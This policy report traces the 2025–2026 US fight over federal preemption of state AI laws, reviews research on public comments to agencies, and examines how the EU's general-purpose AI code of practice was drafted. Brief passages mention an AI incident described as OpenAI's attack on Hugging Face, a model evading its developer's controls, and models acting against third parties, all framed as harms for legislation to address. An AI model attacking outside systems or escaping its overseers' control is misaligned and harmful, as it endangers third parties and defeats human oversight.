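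Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the ban. Cruz himself voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis voted against it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests, because the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it once Blackburn had changed sides.

Nonprofits probably contributed most by publicising a short clause in a very long bill and explaining why the compromise would not protect children. But few Republican senators had much reason to please Demand Progress, the progressive group that organised the nonprofits' letter. Republican governors and attorneys general had more credibility with those senators and could say which state laws they would have to stop enforcing. Blackburn also had her own reasons. At a hearing in May, before most of the campaign, she said that Congress should not block state laws until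 it had passed federal protections. The nonprofits may still have affected the timing, since she accepted the compromise on a Sunday and dropped it the next day, after they objected.

### The executive order of December 2025

House leaders tried again in November 2025, seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. The AI provisions in the defence bill that passed were about how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

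President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws on 11 December. It created the litigation task force, directed the Commerce Department to list state laws the department considered too burdensome, and asked White House advisers to propose preemption legislation. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law was illegal, and Congress would have to pass any broader preemption.

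### The Great American AI Act

By the summer of 2026, some supporters of preemption also wanted strong federal rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks for months.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, set up voluntary federal testing of models, and required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. In return, it would have overridden state laws for three years, but only those that specifically regulated the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

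Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

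Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Preemption had become much narrower since 2025 and came with more duties for developers.

| Date | Proposal | State laws displaced | Duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Nearly all laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Most of the same laws, for five years | None |
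| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Published safety frameworks, among others |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Rules on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |

The 2025 coalition deserves some credit for this trend, because it showed that a ban on state AI laws could not pass even a Republican Senate if it offered nothing in return. But Mythos had also given Republicans a reason to want federal rules in their own right.

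### What the FRONTIER Act required in July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. It required annual independent audits, a requirement Scott Wiener had removed from SB 53. It also counted any loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified under the Act, but not under SB 53.

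The bill gave more duties to larger companies. A "large" developer was one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Independent verification organisations would also assess "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The Commerce Department would license these private bodies after checking their methods and their independence from the industry.

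The assessors' test would have been looser than "independent verification" might suggest. They would have accepted a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For example, if a company expected a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, and there was a 1% chance that it would cause $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. A company with more optimistic forecasts could justify a higher risk of disaster, unless the assessor rejected its figures.

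### The coalition letter of 16 September

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several groups of legislators competed to act first. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and preempt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

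Two days after Stan's article, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included groups focused on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, also signed, as did Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author.

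They made three demands, which they called a minimum: that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards; that independent evaluation of advanced models and their development be mandatory; and that Congress set a floor that states could exceed. The signatories mentioned whistleblower protections and chatbot rules for children only as other measures that deserved attention, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign.

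The table compares these demands with the July FRONTIER Act and three later proposals: Trahan's revision of that bill, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff (D-California), and the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The last three columns draw mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Demand | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
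|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Partly: officials set minimum contents for safety frameworks, but companies set their own risk thresholds | No binding federal safety standards | Largely: no release of advanced models without approval | Yes |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | Yes: private auditors and licensed assessors | Yes: independent verification organisations | Yes: independent verification organisations | Yes: government evaluators inside companies |
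| No override of stronger state laws | No: a single national standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI draft goes well beyond the letter. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the federal AI testing centre require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues note that the centre could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

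This close match is only moderate evidence that the letter worked. The FRONTIER Act already included independent evaluation in July, so the letter cannot have put it there. The signatories emphasized binding standards most, and Trahan's revision still lacks them. Her bill did change on preemption, but by then Obernolte, who had co-led the July bill, was no longer formally attached to it, and Democrats had just won the midterms. She had less need to offer Republicans a national standard, and would probably have found preemption hard to defend to her own party even without the letter.

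The letter most directly targeted the Senate negotiators' draft. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the draft appeared to be a long way from a deal by October. The coalition's objection to preemption may have been one obstacle, but the letter and the dates don't show how much it mattered.

Meanwhile, the White House was moving towards outside evaluation without waiting for Congress. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The coalition still had a reason to want a law, because an administration can drop such a policy far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

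### Who helped to write the bills

Congress has no equivalent of California's record of outside sponsors, so the evidence about drafting comes mostly from what legislators choose to say. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, Representative Scott Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving on the June draft (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). He did not name these contributors or say what they changed.

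Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, is the most likely outside source for one part of the bill. It had backed the same model in California. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the bill for relying on a market of independent verifiers, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The bill matches Fathom's model quite specifically, but no public document shows that Fathom supplied any wording.

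Even less is known about the other two bills. Beyer said in November that his team was still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (quoted in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff said he had spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, but did not say who had made it.

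A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a much clearer origin. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, a statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The bill would have the federal testing centre track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The office's description is good evidence that the statement prompted legislation, although the statement came from inside the industry and some of the signatories were chief executives.

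The best-documented outside draft also came from a company, Anthropic. In October, Politico obtained the bill, which Anthropic had been showing to legislators in confidence, and the company confirmed that it was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would have allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, and it would have preempted some state laws.

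The July FRONTIER Act also uses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. This overlap does not show that Anthropic influenced the Act, because both sets of thresholds could have come from SB 53.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Other safety advocates were just as critical, and within four days of the leak Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Advocates rarely changed a text so quickly in this case, but this one belonged to a company that depends on its reputation for safety. Legislators face no such pressure when a company gives them an unpopular draft that doesn't leak.

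### One national standard or a federal floor

Supporters of a national standard argue that developers release the same model in every state, so 50 sets of rules would multiply their costs without a proportional gain in safety. Peters and Trahan both made this argument for the July bill. The costs also matter more to smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed to exempt most of them. A federal agency with access to classified information is also better placed than a state office to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

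There is also a democratic argument against state AI laws. Because so many AI companies are based in California or sell there, its legislature can in effect set rules for people in Texas, who have no vote in California's elections.

The patchwork of state laws on frontier AI was still small in late 2026. Only three states had such laws, and New York's was largely a copy of California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Companies already have to track some differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but a company that meets that deadline will usually meet California's too.

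Opponents of preemption also worry about what would happen while federal officials wrote their rules. The July FRONTIER Act gave developers at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress combined that delay with the three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act, half the preemption period would pass before most federal protections applied.

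The strongest reason to resist preemption is probably that it could block laws states have yet to pass. Congress could have made audits and incident reporting stricter by replacing SB 53 with the July FRONTIER Act. But in December 2026 Californian legislators introduced bills on independent oversight and self-improving AI that would go much further than SB 53. The Great American AI Act could conflict with some of them if passed as written, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A state can respond to a new danger within months, while Congress had passed no frontier AI law in the three years since it began holding frequent hearings on the subject.

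Supporters of a federal floor seldom mention that it would provide little of the uniformity that attracts industry and many Republicans to federal legislation. Companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones. Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for her state's own safeguards, but she was the draft's only Republican backer in early December.

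### The bills in December 2026 and the new majority

None of these bills has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that not one of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, although Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced a campaign to change that. The main proposals have reached different stages:

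- **Great American AI Act:** still a discussion draft, which nobody has formally introduced.
- **FRONTIER Act:** Obernolte introduced the original in July as H.R. 9925. Trahan released a summary of her revision on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and was still talking to Obernolte about it in December.
- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff introduced it in the Senate around the start of December.
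- **SAFE AI Act:** its sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, a notice from Targeted News Service shows.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election, but no frontier AI bill had passed by early December.

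Democratic control will matter most in committees, where the majority decides which bills get a markup. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. By custom it would pass to the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. She co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment removing the 2025 ban, so a similar ban is unlikely to get through the committee.

Passing a new law will be harder. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Democrats will need Republican support, and some Republicans may ask for preemption in return, as Obernolte did in June. Even Blackburn, who did the most to defeat the ban, was negotiating such a deal with the White House a year later.

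The planned House caucus on AI safety could help find Republican votes. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot amend or advance a bill, so its members will have to persuade the committees. The coalition will then have to decide whether all three of its demands are essential, because a bill with binding standards and independent tests might pass only if it also overrides some state laws.

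## Public comments on AI policy and what governments do with them

Few groups can get their demands into a bill in Congress, but anyone can write to a federal agency that has asked for comments. The agency must consider those comments if it has proposed a rule, but can ignore them if it has only requested information. The White House had no duty to answer the 10,068 submissions it received about its AI Action Plan in 2025, and the plan didn't mention the subject most of them were about.

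### Proposed rules and requests for information

The duty to consider comments comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Levin (2025) explains that for decades courts enforced the duty to respond indirectly, when reviewing whether a rule was arbitrary. In 2015, the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that the Act itself requires agencies to consider and respond to comments. On either basis, a company or nonprofit that sues over a rule can point to a serious objection that the agency never answered.

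A request for information usually contains questions rather than a draft. Officials may use the answers in a report, in a proposed rule or not at all, and there is no rule yet for a judge to strike down. Suppose an agency proposes that employers test hiring software for bias once a year, and a nonprofit shows in a comment that the software changes every month. If the agency keeps the yearly test, it has to explain why. It would not have had to respond to the same comment if it had only asked how the government should approach AI in hiring.

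The prospect of a lawsuit also affects how people write comments, and some of the longest may be written as much for a future judge as for the agency. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while well-funded groups sent enormous comments that seemed intended for "packing the record" before later litigation.

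### The evidence commenters supply

Long technical comments are one reason to worry about information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by supplying more technical material than officials can check. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 federal AI dockets from 10 agencies. They chose only dockets that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

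The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team removed those it considered insubstantial, leaving 2,664. Most of those removed, 10,452, were under two pages long. The team also removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and files without readable text. The AI Action Plan probably accounts for most of the original total.

To find the evidence in each comment, the team first marked up 101 comments by hand, then wrote separate instructions for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. When checked against the hand-marked comments, the model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on finding citations, where 1 is perfect. The team sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length.

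A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a civil society comment cited about nine, or 2.3 times as many. The table shows each group's citation rate as a multiple of the business rate.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
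| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Business commenters did not overwhelm agencies with technical literature. But the gap between industry and civil society is smaller than the headline figure suggests, because companies also comment through trade associations, which cite far more law than their members do. The difference in total citations between trade associations and civil society was not statistically significant.

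Counting citations also misses some of the most useful evidence. A company that describes its own unpublished safety tests may cite nothing, yet give officials information no nonprofit could. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices open to policymakers, because these groups draw on many kinds of source. But they did not record which policies the comments supported, so a group that cited fifty sources in favour of a single ban would also look like an honest broker.

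Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, with no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Only 38 commenters produced 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. If repeated self-citation can lead to information capture, a few prolific nonprofits are as well placed to use it as the companies are.

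Preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42% of the citations to research. About 44% of the distinct preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share will probably rise as recent ones are published. Commenter types did not differ reliably in how much they relied on preprints overall. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. This comparison includes only 117 business self-citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study. They also write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by their figures, 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

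### How often comments change a rule

None of this shows whether officials used the evidence. Tran and colleagues could not test that because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on whether comments change rules is mostly about subjects other than AI, and its findings conflict. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

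Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 suggests that a nonprofit's comment can be cited in the preamble to a final rule without having changed the rule. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love explains that they did so to build a record they could defend in court.

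*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response, which fits Love's explanation. The 42% is not directly comparable with Love's figures, which count citations rather than issues. It can also overstate commenters' influence, because many of the changes were only clarifications.

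### Consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three governments that asked the public about AI and published the replies. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI models whose weights anyone can download.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
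|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open model weights | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Comment period | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Nonprofits | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| What followed | A response linking comments to planned actions | A report that did not show how comments had affected it | A final roadmap with the draft's structure and content |

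Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was truly responsive to them. The evidence is strongest for Colombia. The science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, did not attach it to the call, and published the final version six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap did not identify any resulting changes.

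The verdict on Australia seems too harsh. The government held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables, and its interim response cited specific submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which it presented as an answer to calls for specialised oversight. This concession was modest, and the group operated only until September 2024, but it was more than either of the other governments could show.

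Aaronson and Moreno also criticize the low turnout, since well under 1% of each population took part. No technical consultation is likely to reach 1%, and it matters more who was missing. NTIA announced its call in speeches at Washington think tanks and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. A small group that works with people harmed by AI would probably not have heard the speeches, and might not have had the staff to answer the questions. Events can partly offset these barriers. Australia's consultation overlapped with the report of a public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond.

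### Who wrote to the White House about the AI Action Plan

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office requested comments from 6 February to 15 March and published them in April. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the innovation policy think tank IFP, about 93% of the comments came from individuals, and about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. IFP described most of the individual comments as extremely short and non-substantive. It found 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them.

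Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used an AI model to classify all the submissions and read 45 of them closely. They counted 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last number does not measure nonprofit activity, because it includes individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo. They also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, though one of these expressed a clear opinion about AI policy, calling AI "a huckster scam" with no place in America's future.

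Their close reading showed that OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM preferred voluntary standards, and argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Unlike the rest of the industry, Anthropic asked for mandatory tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks. It also wanted the government to strengthen export controls and keep the federal AI safety institute.

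Civil society groups wrote mostly about the people AI affects. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called for legally enforceable bias audits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the public to be able to comment before agencies bought AI systems. IFP found that think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls, while advocacy organisations concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. The leading AI developers avoided discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

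### Whose requests match the plan

Carvão and colleagues finished their paper in June 2025, before the White House published the plan on 23 July. IAPP's *AI in every home* made the comparison afterwards, using 755 comments from organisations and academics. The table combines IAPP's findings with the requests described by IFP and by Carvão and colleagues.

| Request | Who made it | The plan |
|---|---|---|
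| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and many others | Included |
| More energy and infrastructure for AI | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others | Included, with reductions in environmental rules |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM and others | Included |
| Research into how AI systems work | Various organisations | Included |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funding |
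| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Civil rights groups and many others | Almost entirely absent |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Absent |
| Action on copyright | Nearly all the individuals and numerous organisations | Not mentioned |

Industry did better than rights groups or the public. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, reached a similar result by a different method. They used software to identify the topics in the letters and the plan, and found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development.

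There is reason to doubt that the comments caused these matches. Trump had made American dominance in AI his goal before the White House asked for comments, so companies that wanted fast growth were writing to a government that already agreed with them. He had also signed two orders on AI education and job training before the plan came out. Some of the plan's main priorities came from neither side. For example, only a few organisations had emphasised "woke AI", but the plan made it a top priority, and Trump signed an order on it the day the plan appeared.

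Preemption is the most interesting of the industry's requests because the Senate had rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws only three weeks before the plan came out. The White House went about as far as it could without legislation. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and asked the communications regulator to examine whether state laws interfered with the regulator's work. Companies had asked for preemption, but so had their allies in Congress and the administration, and the comments were probably the least important way the companies made their case.

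### The argument that industry captured the process

More than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House released its own. The leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said in the institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation* that the White House plan was "written by Big Tech interests". Nobody has produced a draft or an email to show that this is literally true, though the claim is easier to defend as a description of who benefits.

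In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make the broadest academic case that regulatory capture is happening. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hype and the hiring of former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

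These numbers measure what journalists reported, and depend heavily on which articles the team chose. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they concerned regulation and capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people labelled each article independently. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but so much initial disagreement suggests that another team might have produced quite different counts.

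Some of the mechanisms are also far from what most scholars call capture. A company that breaks privacy law does not gain control of the regulator by doing so, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not measure causal effects on regulation. The Reuters articles stop in March 2025, four months before the White House published its plan, so they can't show who shaped it. The list is most useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for, such as an unrecorded meeting or an official who owned shares in a company affected by a decision.

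Comments may be the wrong place to look for capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and only nine information management. These are the experts' impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the sparse citations that Tran and colleagues found in business comments. A company whose executives can meet officials in person has less need to put its best evidence in a public file. The lack of information capture in the comments is therefore weak evidence about whether it happens in private, and nonprofits that only answer public calls for comment may be competing where companies are making the least effort.

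### Which comments officials find useful

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. People tend to say that evidence persuades them, whether or not it does. The finding may also apply less well to AI, because an EPA official setting a pollution limit can use a new measurement directly, while much AI policy so far consists of plans and guidance with few numbers to adjust.

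Mass letters do badly on this standard. Steven Balla and colleagues found that comment campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules, though they may still help by attracting the attention of members of Congress. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters about AI and copyright, one from "a skilled artist" and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers said they had made a decent living until recently. In these passages, neither writer says how much work they had lost, when, or to which AI product, which an official would need to know to estimate the damage to the industry.

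When an agency proposes a rule, a small organisation probably makes the best use of its time by submitting a short comment that identifies an unclear phrase, supplies a replacement and includes any data the agency lacks. Such a comment is more likely to succeed than a demand for a different policy. A request for information gives commenters more freedom to propose new policies, because officials have not yet committed to a text, but the outcome depends on whether officials want to act. An illustrator who had sent the White House a careful record of lost commissions in 2025 would still have found nothing about copyright in the plan. When Trump announced it, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, and better evidence from artists would probably not have changed his mind.

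## Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI

About 1,000 people commented on three drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. People who wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan never saw a draft. The EU's drafts are public, so readers can follow a clause from one version to the next and compare it with what companies and campaigners were asking for at the time.

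### Why the AI Act left the details to a code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI according to its use. It set strict requirements for software that screens job applicants, for example, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which could screen applicants, write poems and debug code. That omission became hard to defend after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Council and Parliament then each added rules for such models, but neither suggested a code of practice.

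That idea seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a paper in November 2023 opposing "un-tested norms" for these models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Codes of practice then appeared in the text during the trilogue. No public record shows who put them there. France and Germany were home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies that the new rules would cover.

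Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes this deal as a severe weakening of the Act, but several duties stayed binding. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

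The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or list every risk a developer has to test for. Technical standards would normally settle such questions, but they take years to write and the duties were due to apply from August 2025, so the code was a faster substitute. Following it is evidence, but not proof, of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a European Parliament research note, places the code "at the centre of heated discussions".

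### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, organised the work. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards against them, and how companies should manage them internally. Yoshua Bengio, who was also chairing the International AI Safety Report, led the group on technical safeguards.

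| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation | 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary meeting | Nearly 1,000 people attend |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages | 354 written submissions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages | Comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments | Comments due by 30 March |
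| 10 July 2025 | Final code, with 12 commitments | Companies invited to sign |

After each draft, participants sent written comments through an online platform and attended working group meetings. The chairs also met national officials, members of the European Parliament and, in separate workshops, the companies that develop the models before writing the next version. The final text came out more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May. It had fewer commitments than the third draft, partly because the chairs merged some, so the code did not necessarily become weaker.

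The unpaid chairs drafted the code and could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. However, the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout, and the code would have had no legal effect unless the AI Office and a board of national officials judged it adequate. Companies also had to be willing to sign it. The chairs therefore had great freedom over individual sentences but much less over how strict the code was overall.

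They also signed confidentiality declarations that last until July 2030, so until then they need the AI Office's permission to explain why a clause changed.

### The dispute over access

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation with the German group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. The two groups used confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants, several of them anonymous, and concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on.

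According to the investigation, most participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could otherwise respond only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

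The companies developing the models had several workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had one, after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these groups had one or two people following the whole process, with short deadlines for each draft.

The Commission's announcements support parts of this account. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) confirms that developers had dedicated workshops and says the minutes will be shared with all participants. The investigation's sources said nobody had shared them. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still said only that the chairs "plan" to hold extra workshops for civil society.

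Companies thought the process was unfair to them. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, and an industry complaint put developers at about 4% of participants. That is plausible as a share of individuals, but the share of organisations was higher. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures imply that just over 30 companies were invited to the developers' workshops, out of nearly 400 approved organisations, or about 8%. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", which is misleading because most of the chairs were academics whom the Commission had picked.

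Participants did not vote, so head counts did not matter. A developer who had an hour with the chairs in a small workshop had a better chance of changing a sentence than a rights group whose question ranked eleventh in an online poll. Any participant could ask the chairs for a private meeting, which narrowed the gap for groups with enough staff and contacts to arrange one.

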